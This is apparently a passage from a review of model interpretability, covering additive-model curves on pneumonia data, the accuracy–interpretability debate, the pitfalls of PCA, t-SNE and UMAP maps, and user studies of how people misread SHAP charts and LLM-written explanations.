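Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that they were assuming a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and that they had no ideal way to check this. A trial that sent seriously ill people home at random would have been unethical. The assumption was false for asthma patients, whose risk was low only because of the treatment that the model might lead doctors to withhold.

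Testing the model on new patients from the same database could not reveal the problem. The new patients with asthma had received the same intensive care in hospital, so a model that used the asthma pattern predicted their deaths better. Deleting the asthma term should therefore lower the measured AUC slightly, even though it makes the model safer.

### What the curves taught their readers

The readers already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, so they noticed that the curve conflicted with this and looked for the reason. They learned something about how the hospitals had treated patients, but nothing new about the disease. This kind of check works only where the reader already knows enough to spot the error. A lay reader might have believed the asthma curve, and a doctor could miss a false pattern that sounded plausible or "correct" a surprising curve that was right.

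Other curves revealed problems that the original team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of dying. Caruana and colleagues suspected that the reason, as with asthma, was earlier and more aggressive treatment, and they proposed removing or editing both terms if further investigation confirmed this. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The data contained no patients in that range, because the database recorded both normal and missing heart rates as zero.

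The age curve came closest to suggesting something new about pneumonia. Risk was flat up to 50 and climbed steeply from 66 to 90, with small jumps at about 67 and 86. The researchers wondered whether retirement and changes in health insurance explained the jump at 67, and whether doctors treated patients over 85 differently. They left both questions open and warned against interpreting any of the curves as causal, since adding or removing a feature would change the curves of the features correlated with it.

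So the readers, who had also built the model, mostly learned about the data and formed some hypotheses about the world. The paper reports no experiment in which other doctors studied the curves. Doctors would probably pass a simulation test, because they would only need to add up the points, but they might still fail a transfer test.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

Different methods of fitting an additive model can produce different curves from the same data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compared several of these methods on ten datasets. The four best had average AUCs within 0.002 of each other, but their curves sometimes contradicted one another.

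Suppose, for example, that two features always have the same value, x. A model that gives 0.6x points for the first and none for the second makes the same predictions as a model that gives 0.3x points for each. A reader of the first model would conclude that the second feature doesn't matter, while a reader of the second model would conclude that both matter equally, even though each display shows its model accurately. Real features are seldom identical, but many are correlated closely enough that a fitting method could divide the points between them in different ways with little effect on the predictions.

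Chang and colleagues found a serious case of this in models trained to predict which criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. One model showed no effect of race, while two others with nearly the same accuracy showed a strong one. The first model came from a method that picks the most informative feature at each step and so tends to neglect weaker ones. They warn that such a model can still contain a racial bias, hidden in other features correlated with race. An auditor who saw only the model's curves might wrongly conclude that it had no such bias.

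They also found a pattern like the asthma one in intensive care data, where the risk of dying rose with blood pressure but dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, and the treatment probably lowered the risk. Models built from trees showed the dips, but models built from smooth curves (splines) missed them, so a doctor reading the smooth version would have seen nothing suspicious.

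To test which methods recover the true curves, the researchers kept the real patients but replaced their outcomes with artificial ones generated from known curves. Some tree-based models showed jumps where the true curve was smooth, which is a reason to be careful with the jumps in the pneumonia model's age curve.

In the same experiment, they scored each method from 0 (the worst of the methods compared) to 100 (the best) and took its lowest score across five sets of true curves. On the pneumonia data, the tree-based method closest to Caruana's scored 40 and the spline method scored 3.6. When both methods predicted the real deaths, their AUCs were 0.853 and 0.852. Accuracy therefore gave almost no reason to prefer either method, although the choice could greatly affect what a doctor learned.

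Caruana and colleagues had suggested refitting the pneumonia model on other samples of patients to see whether the jump at 86 persisted. This would help detect chance patterns, but a method that tends to produce jumps may produce them in every sample. Comparing curves from different methods is a better way to check whether the method caused the jump.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

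The statistician Leo Breiman made the classic case for opaque models in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). One culture of statisticians assumes a fairly simple formula for how the data arose and draws conclusions from the formula's weights. The other treats the process as unknown and judges a model by its predictions. Breiman sided with the second and argued that the most accurate models are usually complex. Single decision trees were easy to read but only fairly accurate, while random forests, which Breiman had developed, were very accurate but almost impossible to read. Breiman wanted reliable information about the process behind the data, and argued that a readable model that predicted badly could not provide it.

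Cynthia Rudin took the opposite side in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), which calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Breiman had pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Rudin inferred that at least one is likely to be readable, and that developers should look for it instead of explaining an opaque model afterwards. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, says that a great many real datasets have simple, accurate models. The pneumonia results support Rudin, since the additive model beat a random forest. But Chang's findings complicate the argument, because several readable models may be equally accurate and still disagree.

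*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) notes that many practitioners remained reluctant to give up the accuracy of opaque models and preferred to add explanations later. They had a reasonable argument in medicine. Cooper and colleagues concluded in 2005 that even a small improvement in prediction could do a lot of good because pneumonia is so common and costly.

Additive models are also mathematically limited in how they combine features. Suppose two drugs are each harmless alone but dangerous together. If either drug alone adds zero points, a sum of separate curves must give zero points for both, so it misses the danger. A pair term solves this, but a danger that appears only when three drugs are combined would need a three-way term, which is hard to draw. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy where complex interactions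 dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tables of data, especially small ones.

In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) judge an interpretation by the model's predictive accuracy, by the interpretation's faithfulness to the model, and by its relevance to a particular audience. The dispute over the trade-off has mostly been about predictive accuracy.

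Recent comparisons have generally favoured readable models. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested a new generation of additive models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) describe the results as strong evidence against the supposed conflict between performance and interpretability. Billa and colleagues' own study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models built from boosted trees were the best at predicting quantities and slightly better than the others at sorting cases into two classes. The study did not include opaque models, and it measured readability by counting terms and tree nodes rather than by asking people. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that a neural network designed to show the effect of each feature performed about as well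 as its opaque counterpart.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (September 2026) directly compared additive and opaque models that screen for heart disease using survey answers. A boosted additive model reached 0.8430, and the best opaque model, a large network pretrained on many tables, reached 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005, such as this one, as unimportant. The additive model took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while the pretrained network took more than nineteen minutes.

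On general benchmarks, however, pretrained networks have overtaken other models. One ranking in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, placed carefully tuned neural networks and boosted trees above the pretrained models of the time. By September 2026 the order had reversed. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the company Prior Labs on its own model, ranks that model first on TabArena's 51 datasets, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) says were selected from 1,053 to represent real tables. The model beat the strongest competitor that was not pretrained in 96% of comparisons. The report also estimates how much users of each method would gain by switching to the best method for each dataset: about 5% for the new model and 16 to 17% for tuned boosted trees. This measure exaggerates small differences on tasks that are nearly solved.

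Breiman's view therefore holds again for the top of the rankings, while Rudin's holds for particular tasks such as the heart disease survey. The rankings in the Prior Labs report omit additive models, so they don't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using one. A hospital can measure this by fitting an additive model and an opaque one to its own patients' data. If the opaque model is more accurate, some of its advantage may come from patterns like the one for asthma, which improve the score on admitted patients but mislead doctors about whom to send home.

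## Two-dimensional maps of data with many variables

A person can read one curve for each of the 46 features in the pneumonia data, but biologists now measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. To get an overview of such data, analysts fit a model that represents each sample as a dot on a flat map. This is dimensionality reduction to two dimensions.

People can read such a map without training, though not always correctly. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the Gestalt principles of perception: people see nearby objects as similar and objects in separate areas as different. They compare a map used for exploration to a microscope, because it can reveal things nobody was looking for, such as duplicated samples or a cluster of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. But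 because people form an impression of the map so quickly, a false impression is hard to correct.

Vellido and colleagues expected visual metaphors to introduce subjectivity, and in maps of data it comes from readers' familiarity with geographic maps. On a road map, distances have a scale and every position means something. *Ptolemy* (2026), which describes a system that maps data analyses by similarity, warns that readers bring these assumptions to maps of data, where some of them are false. Dots that are close together are similar, as readers would expect. Two distant dots are probably unrelated, but a pair twice as far apart is not twice as unrelated, and the axes have no meaning. This applies to maps made with UMAP, the method that system uses, and other methods preserve different properties of the data.

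### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest of the common methods. The analyst usually standardises each variable first, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each component is a weighted sum of these values, and the weights are called loadings. The first component is the sum that varies most across the samples, among those whose squared loadings add up to 1. Each later component is the sum that varies most under the same constraint while being uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. The map uses the first two components as its axes.

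Vellido and colleagues explain PCA's lasting popularity by the fact that an expert can trace each axis back to the original variables. But a weighted sum hides how its total came about. Suppose a component has loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 on two variables, and that two samples are average in everything else. The first sample has the standardised values 1 and 2, and the second has 2.5 and 0:

0.8 · 1 + 0.6 · 2 = 2.0

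0.8 · 2.5 + 0.6 · 0 = 2.0

Both samples have the same position on the first axis, although they are 2.5 units apart in the data. The second axis may separate them, but samples that differ only in the third or a later component appear at the same point on the map.

A projection of this kind can shorten distances but never lengthen them. Dots that are far apart on a PCA map therefore represent samples that differ, but dots that are close together do not necessarily represent similar samples.

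### t-SNE

With t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), it is closeness that readers can mostly trust. The method turns distances into probabilities of being neighbours. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between samples i and j in the original data, the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all samples other than i. The width σᵢ is different for each sample. The method sets it so that every sample has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the analyst chooses and which is called the perplexity. Averaging the two directions and dividing by the number of samples n gives one value per pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

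On the map, where the dots are Dᵢⱼ apart, the corresponding value is

qᵢⱼ = (1 + Dᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + Dₖₗ²)⁻¹,

with the sum over all pairs. The method then moves the dots so as to make the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of values as small as it can:

Σ pᵢⱼ · ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

This formula explains why t-SNE keeps neighbours together. If a pair of close neighbours has p = 0.1 and the map puts them so far apart that q = 0.01, the pair adds 0.1 · ln 10 = 0.23 to the divergence. A pair with p = 0.01 that the map puts too close together, at q = 0.1, contributes −0.02. This second error raises the divergence only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and a larger q for this pair leaves less for real neighbours.

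Distances between clusters on the map mean little because p is practically zero for every distant pair. The exponential is about 0.0003 at a distance of 4σ and about 10⁻¹⁴ at 8σ, so the divergence hardly changes if the map swaps the two distances. The arrangement of the clusters therefore depends largely on where the dots started. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) recommends starting from a PCA map to keep more of the overall arrangement.

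Cluster sizes on the map are unreliable because of σᵢ. If one cluster is ten times as spread out as another but otherwise identical, its σᵢ values are also ten times as large. The factors of ten cancel in the formula, so the two clusters appear about equally large on the map if they are well separated.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) builds on the fact that adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. The addition introduces the same factor into the numerator and denominator of t-SNE's similarity formula, so it cancels. Suppose samples are 1 unit apart within clusters and 10 units apart between them. Adding 9,900 to the squared distances, 1 and 100, gives new distances of about 99.5 and 100. The clusters have almost vanished from the data, but the map still shows them just as clearly.

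The researchers also made such an "impostor" for real measurements of 2,638 blood cells. It preserved the order of each cell's neighbours and had much weaker clusters, but its map was nearly indistinguishable from that of the original data. They proved that t-SNE cannot show extreme outliers either. Every sample's probabilities add up to 1, so even a sample far from all the others has neighbours, and the method places it near them.

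Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. A biologist can therefore expect clearly distinct cell types to appear as separate clusters on the map, but cannot infer from two separate clusters how distinct the types are.

### UMAP, self-organising maps and visible distortion

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) first links each sample to its nearest neighbours in the data and then places the dots so that linked samples are close together. Like t-SNE, it favours local structure and involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different maps. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists who study glial cells in the nervous system, states that distances between cell types on a UMAP plot are meaningless. It recommends the plot mainly for a glimpse of how many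 cell types there are.

Readers outside the laboratory rarely get such a warning. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes criticism of a project to sequence the genomes of a million American volunteers. The project had published a UMAP plot of the genomes, coloured by self-reported race. The apparently well-defined clusters were an artefact of UMAP, and the plot included no warning of this.

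A self-organising map is a grid of cells, each with a typical profile of the variables. The method assigns every sample to the cell with the most similar profile and arranges the profiles so that adjacent cells resemble each other. However, the cells are evenly spaced even though the data are not, so two adjacent cells may have nearly the same profile in one part of the grid and very different profiles in another.

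Vellido and colleagues described two ways to make this stretching visible. One is to colour each cell of the map by how well the map preserves the data there. The other is a cartogram, which redraws the cells at sizes that reflect the distortion, much as some atlases size countries by population. Similar aids exist for newer methods. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, 2020) presents an interactive tool that shows how well a t-SNE plot preserves distances and neighbourhoods, and *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* does something similar for UMAP as well. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* flags individual biological cells whose position on the plot is doubtful. These aids make a map less misleading but harder to read, since viewers must combine two displays.

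### What students concluded from the plots

In *Model Literacy*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who can read an ordinary scatterplot understand these maps. They use "model literacy" to mean a person's knowledge of how a model works and how to interpret its output. They recruited 47 university students aged 18 to 25 from computing, business, biomedicine and related fields, then excluded three who had answered unusually fast or slowly, leaving 44.

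The students answered 35 multiple-choice questions with four options each about a dataset of 170 wines. In one PCA question, they saw the loadings and had to pick which relation between two wines' values was impossible, given the positions of the dots. In one t-SNE question, they had to say whether the distance between two marked wines in the data was above average, average, below average or impossible to determine.

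| Questions | Number | Correct | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a plain scatterplot | 5 | 97% | 17 |
| Knowledge of PCA | 5 | 68% | 34 |
| Judgements from PCA plots | 10 | 58% | 67 |
| Knowledge of t-SNE | 5 | 71% | 35 |
| Judgements from t-SNE plots | 10 | 57% | 36 |

Guessing would have given 25%. The students could read the dots almost perfectly, but misjudged what they meant more than four times out of ten. Students who knew more about a method tended to make better judgements from its plots. The correlation was 0.65 for PCA (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.80) and 0.45 for t-SNE (0.18 to 0.66). With each method, 36 of the 44 students did no better on the judgements than on the knowledge questions.

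Xia and colleagues consider t-SNE the more intuitive method because nearness on its maps matches how people judge similarity, and they suggest that users therefore rely less on knowing how it works. But students answered the t-SNE questions almost twice as fast and were wrong just as often, so they may simply have given quick answers that felt right. The PCA questions also involved some arithmetic, which takes time. Three students who knew t-SNE well still got fewer than a third of the judgements right.

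The tests were short, and on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent, their reliability was 0.41 for the five PCA knowledge questions and 0.61 for the t-SNE questions. In theory, a test's correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, which is 0.64 for the PCA questions. The observed correlation of 0.65 is just above that limit, so the reliability estimate, the correlation, or both are probably imprecise.

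A correlation also doesn't show that teaching people the method would improve their judgements. Able or careful students may do better on both kinds of question. The knowledge questions always came first and may have reminded students of what they needed for the judgements. Some students were also told the topics in advance, although adjusting for this barely changed the correlations. Finally, the students were looking at data about wine, a subject in which they had no expert knowledge.

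### The dispute in single-cell biology

Biologists who study single cells are the best-known expert users of t-SNE and UMAP. Each dot on their maps is a cell, and its colour usually shows the cell type. Chari and Pachter (2023) attacked the use of these maps in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average dissimilarity was consistently above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. A dissimilarity of 0.7 means that about 14 of a cell's 30 neighbours are the same in both.

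They also argued that distortion is unavoidable. According to a mathematical result on projections, keeping all distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. To show how arbitrary a map can be, they wrote a program called Picasso that arranges cells in any chosen shape, such as an elephant. By their measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

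One of their examples shows how a map can change a scientific conclusion. Biologists often merge data from two experiments with a program that removes technical differences, then check on a map whether the cells have mixed. Chari and Pachter used each of two such programs to merge the same two sets of pancreas data. Both programs mixed the cells to a similar degree in the merged data, but on the UMAP plots one seemed to have mixed them well and the other hardly at all. A biologist who trusted the plots would have chosen a program because of a difference that UMAP had created.

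Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*. They reproduced the elephant result but objected that it was based only on distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. They measured how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map identified its type correctly. This was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 62% for PCA and the elephant. No method recovered even 40% of a cell's exact neighbours from the original data, so most of the cells near it on a t-SNE or UMAP plot share its type without being its nearest neighbours in that data.

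The cell types in this comparison came from the original studies, which had found them by clustering, so the test was partly circular. Chari and Pachter had noted that common software even passes the same network of neighbours to the clustering and mapping programs, in which case a tidy map cannot confirm the clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on simulated cells whose true types they knew, and got the same result. This answers the charge that the maps are as arbitrary as an elephant-shaped one, but it does not justify using a map of real cells to check clusters from the same software.

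Chari and Pachter agree with Lause and colleagues that the maps distort distances and shouldn't be used for further calculations, but the two groups disagree about using them for exploration. Lause and colleagues recommend the maps for forming hypotheses, which researchers should then test on the full data. Chari and Pachter consider them counterproductive even for that, because users cannot know which patterns are distortions. They also think marking doubtful cells on the map doesn't solve the problem, because it remains unclear which properties the map is supposed to show.

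### Misreadings in published work

The dispute would matter less if researchers did treat the maps as sources of hypotheses. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that the most common use was to confirm something. Researchers took visible separation on the map as evidence that a new measurement could tell apart two groups, such as honeys from different flowers. Researchers compared clusters in 65% of the papers, and in 48% they gave meaning to whole regions, axes or quadrants of the map.

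Such readings can be legitimate on a PCA map, and PCA was by far the most common method in the sample. But Cashman and colleagues also found researchers interpreting distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve those distances, and labelling the meaningless axes "UMAP1" and "UMAP2". Cashman and colleagues do not report how many papers reached a false conclusion as a result.

Specialists in data visualisation do not do much better. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis. They judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, and PCA suitable for comparing distances and densities. Most researchers used t-SNE or UMAP, even for tasks that call for PCA, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for the choice of method. The pattern persisted after two influential guides to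 reading such plots appeared in 2016 and 2019.

Jeon and colleagues use "misuse" to mean a mismatch between method and task, which makes an error more likely but does not mean that one occurred. The guidance isn't settled either. They recommend t-SNE for spotting outliers, partly because people in a user study did this best with t-SNE and UMAP, but Bergam and colleagues proved that the most extreme outliers cannot appear on a t-SNE map.

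Interviews with 12 practitioners suggest why the problem persists. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or pleasant to look at, with well-separated groups, and four had done so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise anything less familiar. Here, the familiarity that Condry recommended seems to have protected the maps from scrutiny.

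### Does knowing the subject help?

Unlike the students with their wines, experts on cells know which cell types are related and can notice when a map misplaces one, as the doctors noticed the asthma curve. The doctors looked for the cause, but a biologist who sees an implausible map can instead change the perplexity and run t-SNE again.

Chari and Pachter argue that users rely on the result they expect both to interpret a map and to decide when to stop adjusting it. The finished map then agrees with what the biologist already believed and looks like independent support for it. Chari and Pachter call such maps aids to confirmation bias. As with the pneumonia curves, knowing the subject therefore offers little protection against false patterns, whether they fit expectations or look like discoveries.

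None of these studies directly compares biologists who understand t-SNE with equally experienced biologists who do not. The students' results suggest that knowledge of the method would help, and the visualisation papers suggest that working with such maps professionally is not enough. It is safer to rely less on the map. Cashman and colleagues describe a study of fruit fly brains in which chemists used PCA to see which molecules might respond to a drug. The chemists found the precise differences hard to interpret from the map and its loadings, so they went back to the measurements and tested each molecule separately.

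## Charts of how much each input mattered to a prediction

A patient with a high risk score usually wants to know what led to it. A common tool for answering this is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It works with any kind of model and gives each feature a positive or negative share of the prediction. The software draws each share as a bar.

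*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) analysed about 2,000 papers on interpreting language models. People who use such models but don't develop them tended to choose SHAP and similar methods, probably because the software is easy to apply. Calderon and Reichart, like Zhong, distinguish between extracting information from a model, in this case by computing SHAP values, and explaining that information to someone.

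### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Suppose a model estimates the chance that a patient has a disease from two features, A and B. Its average output over all patients is 0.10. For one patient, the output is 0.30 given only A, 0.20 given only B and 0.60 given both. SHAP divides the difference between 0.60 and 0.10 by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each contributes:

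| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| B first | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two credits add up to 0.50, which is how far this patient's prediction lies above the average. On their own, A and B would raise the output by 0.20 and 0.10. The remaining 0.20 comes from their combination, and SHAP splits it equally between them.

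The rule goes back to the work of Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide a payoff among cooperating players. For a set of features F, the credit of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the output given only those features. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both fractions are one half. With the 46 features of the pneumonia data there would be about 70 trillion combinations to evaluate, but for models built from decision trees a faster algorithm gives exact values.

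"The output given only A" needs a definition, because most models cannot run with B missing. The software can average the output over values of B taken from all the other patients, or only from those with the same A. If the model ignores B but B is closely correlated with A, the first method gives B no credit, while the second gives it some because A can be guessed from B. Both sets of bars are correct by their own definition, but a reader who doesn't know which definition the software used cannot tell whether the model uses B at all.

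### What the bars leave open

A SHAP chart describes how one prediction departs from the average, but it does not show what would happen if an input changed. In the example, if A became unknown, the output would fall by 0.40, from 0.60 to 0.20, because the joint effect would disappear too. A reader might expect it to fall by only 0.30, the credit the chart gives A.

These charts also don't show whether increasing an input would raise or lower the prediction. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) includes a chart for a patient whose predicted chance of liver disease was 0.76. The patient's cholesterol reading of 3.09 had a bar of +0.05, which means the reading raised the prediction, but it might have done so because it was high or because it was low. To find out, someone has to run the model again with other cholesterol values.

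Even that would show only how the model responds. The longest bar in the same chart, +0.30, was for AST, an enzyme that leaks into the blood when the liver is damaged. A treatment that only removed the enzyme from the blood might lower the model's output, but it would not make the liver healthier.

### Data scientists who could not describe the axis

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how people who build models for a living read such charts. They first watched 11 employees of a large technology company work with a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used charts from an additive model, like the one for pneumonia, and five used SHAP charts of a model built from many decision trees. All 11 received a printed tutorial.

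The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the charts showed a spike in income at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd about it, although the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems the session covered, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

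Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less effort than the SHAP charts. One of the researchers, Caruana, had built the additive pneumonia model, but the team had registered the comparison in advance.

The survey also asked what the axes of the charts represented. For charts of a single prediction, 5.6% of participants described the score axis accurately, 16.4% described it partly, 23.4% only repeated the axis title, and 54.6% did not understand it. For the other two kinds of chart, which summarised the whole model or showed the effect of one feature, 1.9% gave an accurate description. These figures combine SHAP and additive models. Many participants mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true answers, as if A's credit of 0.30 were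 the patient's risk of disease. Some may have known more than they wrote, since the survey was long, at about 44 minutes. An ordinary chart-reading question would not have exposed the error, because someone can pick out the longest bar without knowing what its length measures.

For 97 participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared as the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but just as confident as the others in the explanations and just as willing to use the model. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model as more ready for use than not. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts better and were more reluctant to use the model, though experience didn't guarantee either.

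### Faster answers and more mistakes

In a later experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested whether the charts helped at all. They gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about the same census data and a model fitted to it. One group worked with ordinary programming tools. The others had ready-made charts, some of them in interactive dashboards:

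| Tools | People | Correct answers | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 25 | 59% | 19.7 |
| Additive-model charts | 24 | 44% | 3.9 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 42% | 4.6 |
| Dashboard with an additive model | 22 | 41% | 3.3 |
| Dashboard with SHAP | 23 | 42% | 4.6 |

Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so random choice would have scored 40%. The groups with charts barely beat that. The researchers had included wrong answers that looked obvious from the chart, and many participants picked those, which suggests they were not choosing at random. Kaur and colleagues conclude that people settled for an answer that seemed good enough.

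Even the group with ordinary tools could see a chart, because participants could click for hints and one hint contained a chart of a single prediction. This group used about twice as many hints as the groups with static charts. So the experiment mainly compares giving people charts at once with having them look for information. Looking for information takes longer and seems to make people think harder, but this group still got two answers in five wrong.

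### Adding a written explanation

If practitioners misread the bars, one remedy is to put them into words. *ContextualSHAP* describes software that sends SHAP values and charts to a language model, together with plain names for the features, some background and the type of reader, and asks for a written explanation. Dwiyanti and colleagues tried it on the liver disease model with five lay people and two doctors. Each participant rated three versions on a scale from 1 to 5:

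| Version | Lay people (5) | Doctors (2) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with generic text | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Chart with text adapted to the context | 3.28 | 4.20 |

From the first version to the last, lay people's ratings rose by 1.73 points and the doctors' by 0.95. The doctors said they could interpret the charts from their own knowledge and wanted any text to be short. But they also started closer to the top of the scale, and both groups gained about half of the points still available to them. With seven participants, the difference between the groups is only tentative.

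More importantly, the scores measure how well people felt they understood. The questionnaire asked, for instance, whether the explanation was clear and whether participants were confident they understood the model's reasoning. Nobody had to predict an output or explain what a bar in the chart meant, so a fluent but false text could have scored just as well.

During development, the language model sometimes confused the average output with the prediction for the individual patient (0.10 and 0.60 in the example above). The developers added definitions of both to its instructions to prevent this. The error resembles that of the data scientists who mistook the bars for predictions. A lay reader who relied on the text would have had little chance of catching it.

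For the patient with a predicted chance of 0.76, the text also suggested that one high enzyme reading might be due to alcohol. This may be reasonable as general medical knowledge, but it does not follow from the SHAP values. A patient could easily conclude that the model had detected heavy drinking.

Larger studies also find that people like the text. *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (2025) asked more than 100 people to compare a SHAP chart of a battery's condition with explanations from chatbots, and they favoured the chatbot trained for the task. But everyone saw the chart first, so they already knew something about the prediction when they read the text. Experts consulted for *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, were divided over SHAP charts. Some found them confusing or potentially misleading, and one preferred text to plots.

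Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested text more systematically by showing 128 people seven charts from different explanation methods, with and without text from a language model. With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a scale from 1 to 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. Among the charts without text, participants felt they understood a SHAP chart of a whole dataset least.

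Trust may have increased simply because the text described the charts' benefits, rather than because readers understood the predictions better. The researchers had told the language model to explain how each chart helps users and to include any known improvements in accuracy. According to one text, similar charts had helped factory inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. That figure alone could increase a reader's trust in the prediction. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding, and they recommend that later studies test comprehension.

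### Do people know when they have understood?

People's ratings of their own understanding are an imperfect substitute for tests. In the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, the correlation between participants' confidence and their accuracy in reading the charts was 0.49, which left most of the variation in accuracy unexplained. In the 2024 experiment, the group with ordinary tools was the most accurate but expressed less confidence than the groups with charts.

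*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) compared people's ratings of explanations with their success in a simulation test, in which they predicted the model's output. The five ratings had correlations of 0.65 to 0.83 with one another, but none had an average correlation above 0.24 with success in the test. The study also varied how correct the explanations were. When they were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, and participants' ratings fell more gradually than their test scores. The five ratings therefore seem to measure a general impression of the explanation, and asking more questions of the same kind would not reveal whether people had understood it.

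A person can also read a chart correctly and then draw a conclusion that it does not support. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine lay people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. All of them could name the features with the longest SHAP bars. But four treated the bars as evidence of what would happen if a feature changed, and one said of the negative bars that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Showing participants other charts that did show the effect of changing a feature often failed to correct them, because they used the new charts to confirm what they already believed.

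For the main experiment, the researchers built a chatbot that told people when the chart could not answer their question. The full version then showed them one that could. Of 316 participants, 158 worked with SHAP charts. They practised on two applicants and then answered questions about two new ones without the chatbot. Each question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation".

| During practice | Correct when the chart held the answer | Correct when it did not |
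|---|---|---|
| Chart with a short note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also showed a suitable chart | 80.4% | 65.7% |

On questions the chart could not answer, people with only the chart and a note therefore drew an unsupported conclusion about seven times out of ten. The chatbot users had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, since that would have lowered their scores on the questions the chart did answer. They spent about six minutes longer on the study, however, and some of their improvement may come from the extra practice. The test covered how people read the chart and was not a transfer test.

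These results support using text that states a chart's limits and answers the reader's question. They do not show that a written summary of the bars, like the one in *ContextualSHAP*, would have the same effect. None of these SHAP studies gave one group a chart and another a written summary and tested both on the same questions.

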